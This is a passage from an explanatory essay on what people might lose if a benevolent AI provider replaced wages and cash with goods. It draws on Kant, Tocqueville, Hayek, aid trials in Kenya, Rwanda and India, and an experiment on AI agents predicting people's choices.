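# The autonomy costs of welfare provided by a benevolent AI

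## What an AI provider would replace, and what an autonomy cost is

If AI systems come to do most paid work, people will need another way to get the food, housing, medicine and other things they now buy with wages. One possibility is an AI provider, an AI system or AI-directed institution that works out what each person needs and delivers it. It would replace the older methods of market choice, in which people spend their own money among competing sellers, and self-provision, in which they grow, cook, build or repair things for themselves.

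Even if the provider supplied tasty meals, a warm flat and a better doctor than the family had before, many people would suspect that something was missing. If they are right, what is missing is an autonomy cost, which is whatever a person loses when someone else decides or acts in their place, beyond any loss in the goods received. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied parts of it, mostly in human providers such as governments, charities and spouses.

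### One household, four arrangements

Suppose a household of two adults and a child lives on 100 credits a week, where a credit is what one unit of money buys in ordinary shops. The household could receive these credits in four ways.

| Arrangement | What arrives each week | Who picks the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 credits after tax, as pay for the adults' work | The household |
| Cash | 100 credits from a public fund, without conditions; AI systems now do the adults' old jobs | The household |
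| Mixed | 60 credits in money, plus a food box and a health plan that together cost 40 | The household for the 60, the provider for the 40 |
| Complete provision | Housing, meals, clothes, care and entertainment that together cost 100, and no money | The AI provider |

Measured by cost, the household is equally well off throughout. When cash payments replace its wages, it keeps every choice it had as a shopper and gains time to bake bread and mend the roof. But other people no longer need its work. Employers have no reason to keep the adults content, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies does not depend on the adults' pay. Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, argued that a job gives security partly because somebody depends on the person who does it. People cut off from the recognised economy become expendable, she wrote, "at least in the eyes of tyrants". Her short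 blog post offers an argument but no data. If she is right, the household loses this security before it receives any goods in kind.

The cheque itself does not cause that loss. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes an American trial in which about 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked only 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group. Unlike the household in the cash arrangement, however, they still had jobs available to them.

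Under the mixed arrangement, the family also can no longer decide how to spend 40 of the 100 credits. Even if the food box happens to hold exactly what the family would have bought, they can't choose a train ticket instead of the fish, or decide next month to eat cheaply and save.

When the AI provides everything, the household no longer does the rest of its shopping. It also cannot save money, lend it to a cousin, give it to a cause, or switch suppliers when it is dissatisfied. The family stops providing for itself too, or does so only with the provider's permission. Its meals arrive cooked, and it can grow vegetables only if the provider includes soil and seed in the bundle.

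The bundle may also fit the household badly. The mismatch cost is the gap between what the bundle costs and what it is worth to the household. A planner who knew the household perfectly could in principle eliminate it. An autonomy cost is any loss that would remain even then.

### Autonomy, agency and paternalism

The word "autonomy" has more than one meaning. In philosophy, personal autonomy means having authority over one's own affairs. In self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, felt autonomy means experiencing one's actions as willing and self-endorsed. Agency is the capacity to set goals and act effectively on them.

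Felt autonomy, personal autonomy and agency usually go together, but they need not. A father under complete provision may enjoy every dinner and feel that he lives just as he likes, although nobody has ever asked him what he wants to eat. He has high felt autonomy but no personal autonomy over food. His sister, who still gets cash, has full authority over her pension, but she picks a fund the evening before the deadline, nagged and resentful. She has personal autonomy but little feeling of it. A prisoner who teaches himself law and wins his appeal has plenty of agency but hardly any authority over his own day. Someone recovering from a stroke may hold every legal right but be unable to use them for some weeks.

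Paternalism is acting in place of, or against, a person's judgement about their own affairs for that person's own good, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A son who hides his father's cigarettes to protect his health acts paternalistically, even if the father thinks he has mislaid them and feels no worse. An official who rations petrol in a shortage also takes a decision away from drivers, but this is not paternalistic because the aim is to leave enough for everyone.

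So evidence about one of these does not settle the others. If a survey found that people living on AI provision were content and felt free, we would learn a good deal about felt autonomy, but not whether they had any authority over their lives or could still run a household if they had to.

### Why assume a benevolent provider

The AI provider in the example is benevolent, meaning that it aims at its recipients' good and is competent at achieving it. A real one might not be, but this assumption rules out harms that come from a bad provider. A hostile provider could starve people, and an incompetent one could send insulin to the wrong house, but neither disaster would show whether there is anything wrong with being provided for. Any harm that remains under the assumption comes from the arrangement itself.

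Even if we assume that an AI provider means well and does its job well, it may be accountable to nobody, and its recipients may have no way to tell whether its good will is going to last.

### Kant and Tocqueville

Two writers gave the worry its classic form, and both assumed a kindly ruler. Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), held that law exists to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, and that it cannot aim at happiness because people disagree about what happiness is. "No-one can compel me to be happy in accordance with his conception" of welfare, he wrote. He then imagined a "paternal" government, which treats its people as a father treats his children. Its subjects could only rely passively on the ruler's judgement of how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism".

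"Despotism" is a surprising word here, since Kant elsewhere used it for a state in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out, according to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* entry. Here the fault is taking the citizens' happiness as the state's purpose. A ruler can do this without being cruel or mistaken about what is good for people. But his subjects have no rights, so whatever they receive is a favour.

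Kant was writing about law, which compels. His description would not fit an AI provider if households could turn down its offer and take cash instead. It would come much closer to fitting a provider that supplied everything in an economy where nobody could earn or buy, because a household that refused would go without.

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville feared what such care would do to people over time. He imagined the citizens of a future democracy living under "an immense and tutelary power" that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would see to their security, supply their necessities and manage their main concerns. A parent also does these things, but to prepare children for adulthood, whereas this power would keep its subjects "in perpetual childhood". They would have less and less occasion to use their own will, and would eventually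 lose the ability to think, feel and act for themselves.

Tocqueville thought the danger was greatest in small matters. He was "inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones" because obedience on a few grave occasions burdens only a few people, while subjection in minor affairs affects everyone daily and weakens the habit of deciding. The weekly groceries are one of these little things. He much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, but he didn't think elections would cure the problem, because he expected people who had given up running their own lives to choose their rulers badly.

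Tocqueville had no evidence for this decline, and he said himself that nothing like it had ever existed. In his account, past rulers could not direct each subject's life in detail, partly because they lacked the necessary information and administrative machinery, both of which a competent AI provider would have.

Tocqueville's claim and Kant's are independent. If people stayed sharp and self-directed while everything was provided for them, Tocqueville would be wrong, but Kant's objection would be unaffected. Someone unpersuaded by Kant's argument about rights could still worry that unused abilities waste away, a prediction that experiments and history can provide evidence about.

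### Where current proposals fall

So far, technology leaders have mostly proposed giving people money. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in April 2026 that the best answer to unemployment caused by AI is "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). This is the cash arrangement with a larger sum. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income.

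Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has put more weight on ownership. His *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed taxing companies and land to spread the wealth that AI would create. Knight reports that by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments were enough on their own, and favoured either a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute". OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund whose returns could go directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, reports Altman's own suggestion that large companies fill the fund by handing over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory".

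A dividend from a fund is still money, which the household can spend as it likes. Universal basic compute, which gives each person a share of AI computing capacity, is closer to an in-kind transfer (aid given as particular goods or services). But a household could still get cash if it were able to sell its share.

The sums under discussion are also too small to replace wages and would only top them up. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take a 50% stake in AI companies, which Altman told him was too high (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, the investor Peter Diamandis (2026) estimates that this plan would initially pay each American a little over $1,000 a year, or about $20 a week. He also added up two gifts of shares announced in October 2026, one from Anthropic to a public benefit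 fund and one from Musk to American children, which together came to roughly two days of the country's wages and benefits.

Musk's longer-range vision is further along the scale. Fortune (2026) described it as a world in which money is irrelevant and robots, more numerous than people, supply health care and other services. Stanciuc (2026) reported that in September Musk again coupled a universal high income with better health care for all. A cheque plus medical care from machines could amount to the mixed arrangement. A world without money need not mean complete provision, because people might still decide for themselves what to order from the robots. In none of these plans does an AI system choose a household's entire living. Complete provision is a limiting case, useful because the possible autonomy costs are easiest to see there, though some of them would appear in milder form under much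 less complete provision.

### Compared with what

Complete provision should be compared with the lives people lead now, and hardly anyone has full autonomy. A household living on wages may spend half its income on rent and have little left to spend as it chooses. An employer sets the adults' hours and can dismiss them. Some sellers use advertising and apps designed to catch them in weak moments. Kant observed that the welfare of the poor depends heavily on the will of the rich, and he thought this compatible with equality before the law. He also denied the vote to domestic servants, shop assistants and labourers, on the ground that people who let others make use of them are not their own masters. By that standard, a wage earner already lacks independence, and a move from wages to unconditional cash might well increase personal autonomy.

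How well people live without wages depends heavily on their circumstances. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review from Google DeepMind, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) found that retirees are generally content if they chose to stop working, while people who lose a job against their will become less satisfied with their lives. They treat spouses who live on a partner's income as a possible analogue for people who rely on centralised AI production. These spouses' wellbeing also depends mainly on whether the arrangement suits them, although financial dependence can make an unhappy relationship harder to leave. Chan and colleagues warn that no such group is a direct analogue for any particular future. Spouses, for example, usually live in a society with many other employers and possible partners.

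Cash is a better baseline than wages for measuring the costs of having someone else choose, because moving from cash to complete provision changes only the choosing and the household's own production. It is also the realistic alternative to a bundle, since wages may no longer be on offer once AI systems do the work, but the same wealth could be paid out as money. Moving from wages to complete provision changes people's work as well as their choosing, so wages are the right baseline for the costs of no longer being needed.

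A real provider might also deliver far more than 100 credits' worth. A household could reasonably accept an autonomy cost in exchange for a much richer life, so proving that the cost exists would not prove that provision leaves the household worse off overall.

There are seven ways in which the household might end up worse off:

- The goods may not fit what its members want. This is a mismatch cost, and unless researchers measure it separately they will mistake it for a loss of autonomy.
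- It loses decision rights, meaning the authority to make particular choices, and people may value these even when the result would have been the same.
- Living by someone else's plan may frustrate psychological needs, felt autonomy among them.
- The provider may treat its members paternalistically, which could wrong them even if they are happy with what they get.
- Their lives may lose meaning when nothing they need depends on their own effort.
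- The provider has power over them that they do not control, and some philosophers count this as a loss of freedom even if the provider never uses it.
- They may stop opposing those in power once their whole livelihood comes from one source.

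## What people lose or gain when goods replace money

A household that gets goods instead of money may lose nothing. If it would have spent 30 credits a week on food anyway, a free food box worth 20 frees 20 credits for other things. Economists call an in-kind transfer infra-marginal when the person would have bought at least that much of the good with cash. A transfer is extra-marginal if it contains more than the person would have bought. Part of it is then worth less to them than the money would have been, and this difference is the mismatch cost. Economists usually call it a deadweight loss, because the giver pays for value that the recipient doesn't receive.

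### A worked example

Suppose the household's wellbeing depends on food, f, and everything else, g, according to the function

U = f^0.3 × g^0.7

and that a unit of either costs one credit. With this function, the household always spends 30% of its money on food. Out of 100 credits in cash, it buys 30 units of food and 70 units of other things.

Every other combination has a cash value, which is the sum of money that would leave the household equally well off. Doubling both f and g doubles U, so the cash value is

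100 × (f/30)^0.3 × (g/70)^0.7

| What arrives | What the household ends up with | Cash value | Mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cash | 30 food, 70 other | 100 | 0 |
| 20 food, 80 cash | 30 food, 70 other | 100 | 0 |
| 40 food, 60 cash | 40 food, 60 other | 97.9 | 2.1 |
| Fixed bundle, no cash | 50 food, 50 other | 92.1 | 7.9 |

Suppose a household given cash would buy 30 units of food. If it is given 20 units of food instead, it buys 10 more and lives exactly as it would have on cash. If it is given 40, it has 10 more than it wants and can't sell them. Doubling that surplus to 20 nearly quadruples the household's loss, because the first unwanted unit displaces something the household wanted only slightly more than food, and each further unit displaces something it wanted more than the last.

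Resale reduces the loss. If neighbours will pay 0.8 credits for a unit of food, a household with 40 units of food and 60 credits sells 5.5 units, which leaves it with a bundle worth 98.4. A household with the fixed bundle sells about 16 units and recovers roughly half of its loss. If neighbours paid the full shop price, neither household would lose anything.

Now suppose the household receives 100 credits that shops accept only for food. It buys 100 units, eats 30 and sells 70 at 0.8 credits each, which pays for 56 units of other things. A rule meant to make people eat more would therefore leave this household eating exactly as much as it would with cash, but with less of everything else. Its 100 credits would be worth only as much to it as 85.5 in cash.

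### Refugees living on food money

Siu, Sterck and Rodgers (2021), in *The Freedom to Choose*, derived this prediction from a theory that goes back to Southworth in 1945, and tested it in Kalobeyei, a refugee settlement in Kenya. Few closely studied cases come nearer to complete provision. Only 5.9% of surveyed adults worked for an income, and most households lived entirely on food assistance from the World Food Programme, which paid $14 per person per month. At first, recipients could spend this money only on food at licensed shops, because the Kenyan authorities feared that cash might finance terrorism. In June 2019 the programme lifted the restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement.

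Where refugees lived in the village depended on when they arrived. The two halves that the researchers compared had filled up over the same months, so the families in them were much alike before the change. The researchers surveyed 896 households five months after the change.

Among households still on restricted transfers, 69% had resold food for cash in the previous month and 78% had bartered it. They sold maize for 18% less than it cost in the shops, and wheat flour for 38% less. Households with unrestricted money were 10 percentage points less likely to resell food. They spent about 25% more on things other than food, including more on alcohol, tobacco and meals out. But Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in calories, variety of diet, spending on food or food insecurity, much as the theory predicts.

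People with unrestricted money were also more satisfied with their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations. This result is less secure than the others because it lost statistical significance in one check that used fewer control variables, and because 38% of the variation in answers depended on which interviewer asked the question.

Despite these gains, only 39% of the households with unrestricted money said they preferred it, while 59% thought the two systems were similar. The researchers attribute this to debt. In their sample, 89% of households owed money to their food retailer, on average more than a month's transfer per head. Shopkeepers gave credit to hungry families after a theft or a late payment, and kept the customer's payment card as a guarantee. A mother whose grocer holds her card may be free to buy shoes under the programme's rules, but in practice she still has to go through the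 grocer. Households that did not depend on their retailer benefited more from lifting the restriction.

People in Kalobeyei had little else to live on, as they would under complete provision, but others decided less for them. Even households on restricted transfers chose which foods to buy. A provider that sent ready-made meals would leave them less choice than the restricted transfers did.

### Trials of smaller transfers

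Most trials have given modest aid to people who otherwise ran their own lives. In about 200 Mexican villages, the economist Jesse Cunha compared households that received a food basket with those that received cash from the same government programme. According to *Cash or In-Kind Transfers* (2024), a policy note on 13 aid programmes, his 2014 study found hardly any difference in how much food people consumed overall. The basket gave mothers and children more vitamin C, iron and zinc, but it cost 18% more to distribute.

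Later researchers followed up the Mexican children after four to ten years. Those whose families had received food did as well on standardised tests as those whose families had received nothing, while those whose families had received cash scored 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations lower. Both kinds of aid had increased child labour, which probably harmed learning, and the extra iron and zinc in the food may have protected the children who got it. If so, the food basket benefited children, who would not have decided how to spend the cash. The mismatch cost in the worked example leaves out such benefits because the example treats the household as a single person.

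Money did better in Rwanda. For *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) ran a randomised trial in 248 villages, among poor households with a pregnant woman or a child under five. Some villages were offered Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme, and others got cash from the charity GiveDirectly. Nobody knew in advance exactly what Gikuriro would cost, so the researchers varied the size of the cash transfers around their best guess and then calculated the effect of a transfer that cost the same.

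Gikuriro cost $142 per household. After 13 months it had raised savings, but not consumption, variety of diet, wealth or children's growth. Cash of equal cost did more for consumption and let households pay down debt and buy assets, though it did not improve children's health either. A much larger transfer, costing $567, also improved diets, slightly improved children's growth and reduced child deaths. McIntosh and Zeitlin did not test an equally expensive version of Gikuriro, so their trial can't show whether a more generous programme would have done as well as the larger transfer.

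Gikuriro is also a poor proxy for a bundle of goods, because much of it consisted of lessons in farming, nutrition, hygiene and saving. The trial therefore mostly compared money with teaching. The researchers estimated that a household that took part in everything received about $70 worth of training and inputs, of which only about $5 was materials.

In an earlier version of *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021) tested the common argument that aid should be restricted because people will waste money they can spend freely. They randomly gave some households their cash in one lump sum and others in monthly instalments, and let a third group choose. Many people wanted the instalments. If rigid aid prevents such waste, it should most help people who have trouble controlling spending, their own or other people's. But neither instalments nor Gikuriro did more for those who had reported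 these problems than for everyone else.

*Cash or In-Kind Transfers* concludes that cash generally did as well as goods or better across the 13 programmes it covers, and cost less to deliver. In Ecuador, delivering food cost $11.46, compared with $2.99 for cash. In Yemen, people who received food consumed more calories, while those who received cash had a more varied diet. In Pakistan, vouchers for fresh food reduced stunting among young children, but not the number who were too thin for their height. The vouchers also lowered the children's haemoglobin, possibly because families could use them only in certain shops with limited stock.

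In a few places, providing goods worked better than giving cash alone. In one programme in Niger, food improved diets more than cash did. In another, children whose families got both food and cash had half as many cases of moderate malnutrition as children whose families got only one. Cash is cheaper to deliver, but that advantage may not apply to an AI provider, whose robots might deliver a food box almost as cheaply as a bank delivers money. The evidence on health is more applicable to an AI provider, and it does not show that either cash or goods are always better.

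### Why some women preferred rice

In theory, a gift of rice is worth exactly its market price to a household if it is infra-marginal, meaning no larger than the amount the household already buys. *Deadweight Losses or Gains from In-kind Transfers* (Abbink, Datt and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in Nashik, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The researchers offered 250 low-income households a choice between 5 kilograms of rice, which cost 160 rupees in local shops, and various sums of cash. Every household already bought at least that much rice each month, so taking the gift would save a family 160 rupees even if it wanted no extra rice.

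Each household's rice buyer, a woman in nine out of ten cases, chose between the rice and each of nine sums of money, from 50 to 500 rupees. The buyer then drew one of the sums from a bag and received whichever option they had chosen for that sum, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Both the rice and the cash came as vouchers for the same local shop, so they were equally easy to collect. The researchers ran the experiment three times during 2019.

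The women valued the rice at 179 rupees on average, 19 more than its price, but their valuations varied widely. In 14% of cases the woman turned down even 500 rupees, and in 33% she took 50 rupees instead of rice priced at 160. More than half took the cash when offered 150 rupees, so the typical woman valued the rice at slightly less than its price. The average is above the price only because of the women who refused every sum.

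Abbink and colleagues attribute the high valuations to bargaining inside the household. Suppose a wife buys the rice out of her food budget, and her husband takes a fifth of any extra cash. Free rice saves her 160 rupees. She would need 200 rupees in cash to be equally well off, because her husband would take 40. In general, if she controls a fraction α of the household's cash, the rice is worth 160/α rupees to her.

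The results fit this account fairly well. Women in households headed by a man valued the rice at 190 rupees on average, compared with 151 rupees among women who headed their own households. Some women also said they chose rice because cash might be spent on other things, and this was more often the main reason in households headed by a man. A respondent in an earlier Indian survey put it more bluntly, saying "Nobody will snatch rice". But bargaining can't explain why some women took 50 rupees instead, since a wife with little control over cash should want the rice more. A high valuation also doesn't mean that the household as a whole gains, because what the wife keeps by choosing rice is no longer available for her husband to spend.

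By the third round, the share of women who refused every sum had fallen from 18.5% to 6.6%. The researchers think some wives had meanwhile renegotiated who controlled the money. Their article *In-kind transfers* (Ideas for India, 2024) concludes that there is a case for letting people choose between rice and money, not that governments should hand out rice instead of money.

### Which reasons for goods would survive abundance

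Some givers want a say in how recipients live, but economists have several other explanations for why governments give goods instead of money. Most of these assume that goods are scarce.

Giving goods instead of cash can help direct aid to the people who need it most. Everyone wants cash, but few well-off people will queue for a sack of coarse flour, so those who turn up are mostly poor. This is useful when there isn't enough for everybody, but a provider with plenty for all would have no reason to discourage anyone from claiming.

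Cash also increases demand in a village and may push up the price of food, while a delivery of food adds to the supply and brings the price down. According to Abbink and colleagues, Cunha and other researchers found in 2019 that food deliveries in the Mexican programme lowered prices and substantially benefited poor villages. If machines could grow and ship more food whenever demand rose, its price would hardly change. But cash for everyone could still drive up the price of things that machines can't make more of, such as flats with a sea view, so a provider might still have a reason to allocate those directly.

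Young children do not control their family's money, even when there is plenty of it. This is a reason to provide school meals and vaccines, but it does not justify choosing what their parents eat. Goods also do not always reach the child. In Uganda, according to *Cash or In-Kind Transfers*, cash raised young children's cognitive scores but fortified food did not, probably because other family members ate some of the food.

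Spouses would also still bargain with each other in a rich society. An AI-funded government could weaken this argument for goods by paying each adult separately, although a domineering husband might still demand his wife's share. In the Ecuador trial, food, cash and vouchers all reduced controlling behaviour and violence by partners by similar amounts, which suggests that goods are not always necessary to protect women.

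Goods are clearly better than money when the shops are empty, as they may be in a famine. A provider that supplied everything could also leave people with nowhere to shop. If nobody buys groceries, the grocers close, and a family that later asks for cash has nowhere to spend it. The family would then need the provider's goods, but only because the provider had replaced the market.

### Which studies measured autonomy

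Almost none of this research measured autonomy. The main outcomes in Rwanda were consumption, diet, health and wealth. The Indian experiment measured what people would give up for rice, and the Kenyan refugee study came closest with its question about life satisfaction. The Ecuador trial recorded controlling behaviour by partners, which restricts a woman's authority over her own affairs, but that restriction comes from her partner rather than the giver.

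The exception is another Kenyan trial. In *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, Shapiro (2019) tested whether people do better with the aid they value most. The trial's registration, *Evaluating the impact of recipient choice in aid provision* (Shapiro, 2017), describes a plan to enrol 3,000 people in three groups. The programme would be farming lessons for one group, seeds and fertiliser for another, and 25 vaccinated chicks with some feed for the third. Shapiro asked each person how much cash would be as good as the programme, then randomly assigned them to receive either the programme or a cash payment equal to its cost, between $15 and $120.

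Six months later, people who had happened to receive the option they valued more did not have higher consumption, greater food security, more assets, better psychological wellbeing or stronger feelings of autonomy than the rest, and Shapiro could rule out effects of any meaningful size. This counts against the idea that a small gift does much more good when it matches what the recipient wants. It is weaker evidence about whether people know their own interests, since someone who has never kept chickens may not know what 25 chicks are worth to him.

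Cash also left people about as well off materially as the programmes did, but those who received it reported stronger feelings of autonomy and respect. The trial assigned aid at random, so nobody chose which form they got, but people with cash could still decide how to use it. Their answers are evidence about felt autonomy, not personal autonomy, and we can't tell from them whether the feeling would last longer than six months.

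### From a supplement to everything

The rice on offer in Nashik was only about 30% of what a household ate in a month. A family with its own income can make up for an unsuitable box of goods by buying less of what is in it and more of what is missing. It could not do this if everything were provided as goods, because it would have no money to spend.

Suppose a household wants to divide its 100 credits equally among ten kinds of goods, and its wellbeing follows the same type of function as before, with equal weights. The provider misjudges its tastes and sends three times as much of five kinds as of the other five. If everything comes in kind, the household gets 15 units each of five kinds and 5 units each of the rest. If only part of the budget comes in kind, the provider misallocates that part in the same proportions, and the household spends the remaining cash as it likes.

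| Supplied as goods | Left as cash | Value to the household |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 98.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 86.6 |

A trial in which this provider supplied 60% of everything the household used would show no mismatch cost. The same provider, making the same mistakes, would waste more than 13 credits out of 100 if it supplied everything. The exact figures depend on the function and on how wrong the provider is. But whatever its tastes, a household can use its own cash to fill the worst gaps, so the last few credits it keeps in cash are the most valuable. Small trials are therefore likely to understate the mismatch cost of complete provision.

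Resale would probably help less as well. In the model by Siu and colleagues, people who live on aid sell surplus food to people who earn wages. As long as the resale price is below the shop price, it equals

shop price × total wages ÷ (γ × total aid)

where γ is the strength of people's desire for other goods relative to food. As wages shrink, so does the resale price, and if nobody earns anything there are no buyers with money. Neighbours with different tastes could still barter, as families in Kalobeyei did when they exchanged maize for charcoal and greens. They lost about as much value that way as by selling, and under complete provision they could do it only if the provider allowed it.

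A rich provider could make up for sending the wrong mix of goods by sending more. About 115 credits' worth of goods in the same wrong proportions would leave the household in the last table as well off as 100 credits in cash. But this works only while the household still wants more of what arrives. Someone who wants a train ticket to see his sister gains nothing from more dinners once he has eaten.

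The refugees in Kalobeyei were so poor that their most urgent wants were fairly easy to guess, and 73% of the households surveyed were severely short of food. Even so, restricting their money to food led some of them to sell part of that food at a loss. Wealthier people spend much more of their income on things that vary from person to person, such as hobbies, travel and gifts, so a provider in a rich society would have to know far more about each household to avoid the same waste.

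## Whether an AI planner could know what people would have chosen

If an AI provider knew exactly what each household would have bought with cash, it could deliver those goods and the mismatch cost would disappear. Economists have argued for a century about whether any planner could know this much. Three separate problems stand in the way:

- Computing an allocation: even a planner with a full list of everyone's wants and of all available resources must still work out who should get what.
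- Collecting existing preferences: people know what they like, but much of this knowledge is in their heads and they struggle to put it into words.
- Preferences that form only through choosing: until people have tried something or turned it down, they may have no preference for a planner to collect.

Faster computers help with computing, and better data helps with collecting. Neither can supply a preference that nobody has formed yet.

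### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by attacking Otto Neurath's idea of a "natural economy", planned without money. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, break his argument into three steps. If nobody can privately own factories, land and machines, nobody can buy or sell them. If nobody trades them, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, a planner can't tell which workable way of making something wastes the least. Engineers can work out how much copper a block of flats needs for electric heating, but not whether the copper would do more good in a hospital.

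The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by watching its stocks of goods. It would lower the price of a good when stocks piled up and raise it when they ran down. By 1967 he thought even this method was old-fashioned. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, arguing that a computer could now solve all the equations in less than a second.

But Lange's board had a source of information that a complete provider would lack, because its citizens still chose what to buy. If they bought more shoes than the board expected, stocks fell and the board learned that it had underestimated demand. Under complete provision, stocks of shoes fall exactly as fast as the provider ships them, whether or not anybody wants them.

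Friedrich Hayek thought a planner would find it harder to gather the facts than to compute with them. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the facts a planner needs are never all in one place. Most are small and soon out of date, such as a parent's knowledge that her son has refused eggs since Tuesday. Prices let people act on such facts without reporting them to anyone. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why.

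### Whether AI can collect scattered knowledge

The main current case that AI has changed this comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy and use, and can process far more of it than any human manager. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers. Let λ be how many times more a manager's effort yields when headquarters coordinates everything, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated yield that a manager could get alone. Once local knowledge can travel, central ownership is more efficient whenever

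λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get 20% of the yield on their own, for example, coordination would have to raise the yield by more than 60%. If they can't pass on their knowledge, it is better in the model to leave ownership with them. When there are many branches, a headquarters that can handle only half of them needs twice as large a λ to meet the corresponding condition, so AI that removes this limit makes centralisation easier to justify.

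Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart, whose headquarters used live sales data to decide what each shop should stock. But customers could leave an unwanted item on the shelf, and the company learned from that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model is also about who should run shops and factories, not who should choose a family's dinner. They concede that predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes, though they expect such gaps to shrink as AI improves.

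In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines said that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not because planners lack intelligence.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper accept that AI seriously weakens the older arguments, but they think someone would still have to tell the planner what to aim for, even if its data were flawless. Suppose a drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars would give a dying patient two or three more months. A planner told to preserve life would supply it, while one told to get the most health from its budget would treat somebody else. Gmeiner and Harper say that market prices settle such conflicts by sending resources to those who value them most. But prices also reflect who can afford to pay, so they are not a neutral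 measure of the best use.

An AI provider could avoid much of this difficulty by buying its supplies from competing firms. It would then know what copper and fish cost, and would only have to work out how each household would spend its 100 credits.

### How well AI agents predicted individual choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how much an AI agent can learn about a person's preferences. Between February and April 2026 they ran an online experiment and analysed the results for 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, for example between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and made 13 more similar choices themselves.

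The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the instructions the person had written. The researchers judged each agent by its match rate, the share of the person's later choices that it predicted correctly. An agent's picks could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

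| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Because random guessing would have scored 50%, most of the agents' success came from knowing how people in general choose. A person's own record added only nine percentage points. The agent with that record was right 99% of the time on easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, and about 70% on the rest.

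A more intelligent model might not have done much better with the same information. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results to Claude. A provider with years of records might do better, but some of the wrong guesses may be about people who would not choose the same way twice. A wrong guess also does a person little harm if the two options are almost equally good.

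People described their own tastes poorly. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, after looking at a person's choices, the match rate rose to 73%. Two well-chosen past decisions were as informative to an agent as the person's own instructions. People also didn't know which agent understood them better. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly more than chance.

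Watching people choose works better than asking them what they want, but a household that receives everything in kind makes few choices to watch. The provider would also have to decide what to do when a household's stated wishes conflict with its past choices. In the experiment, the two agents disagreed about a quarter of the time. When the researchers gave an agent both kinds of information, Claude sided with the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The weight given to a household's stated wishes would therefore depend partly on which company trained the provider.

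Small gambles are also much simpler than planning a household's week, because the agents had only two options to consider each time and nobody else's wishes mattered.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

Hayek's followers now mostly emphasize the knowledge that people create by choosing. Boettke and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* that trading produces prices, which don't exist beforehand for an algorithm to gather. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar point in Project Syndicate in 2023. He called AI planning a superficial answer to Hayek, who cared as much about how an economy creates information as about how it uses it.

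Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the Walkman, a portable tape player, as an example of a product that people wanted only after trying it. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they liked taking music with them. A planner who had correctly reported in 1978 that nobody wanted such a player would have been wrong about what people would choose once they had tried it.

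An AI provider could perhaps have thought of the Walkman too. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, denies that AI could replace the entrepreneurs whom planning removes. But an AI system that can design a new product could also test it in a few thousand homes. It would need such tests because even sellers often misjudge what people want. Gmeiner and Harper cite research in which around 40% of new consumer products failed. In a market, a seller discovers a failure when customers don't buy the product. A provider whose recipients can't refuse needs another way to find out, and the obvious one is to check whether they are satisfied.

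### How deliveries change what people want

Satisfaction is a poor check on a plan if the plan has helped to produce it. This could happen in four steps:

1. The provider estimates what a person likes from how they have behaved.
2. It delivers goods that fit the estimate and leaves out others.
3. The person gets used to what arrives, builds habits and friendships around it, and loses touch with the rest.
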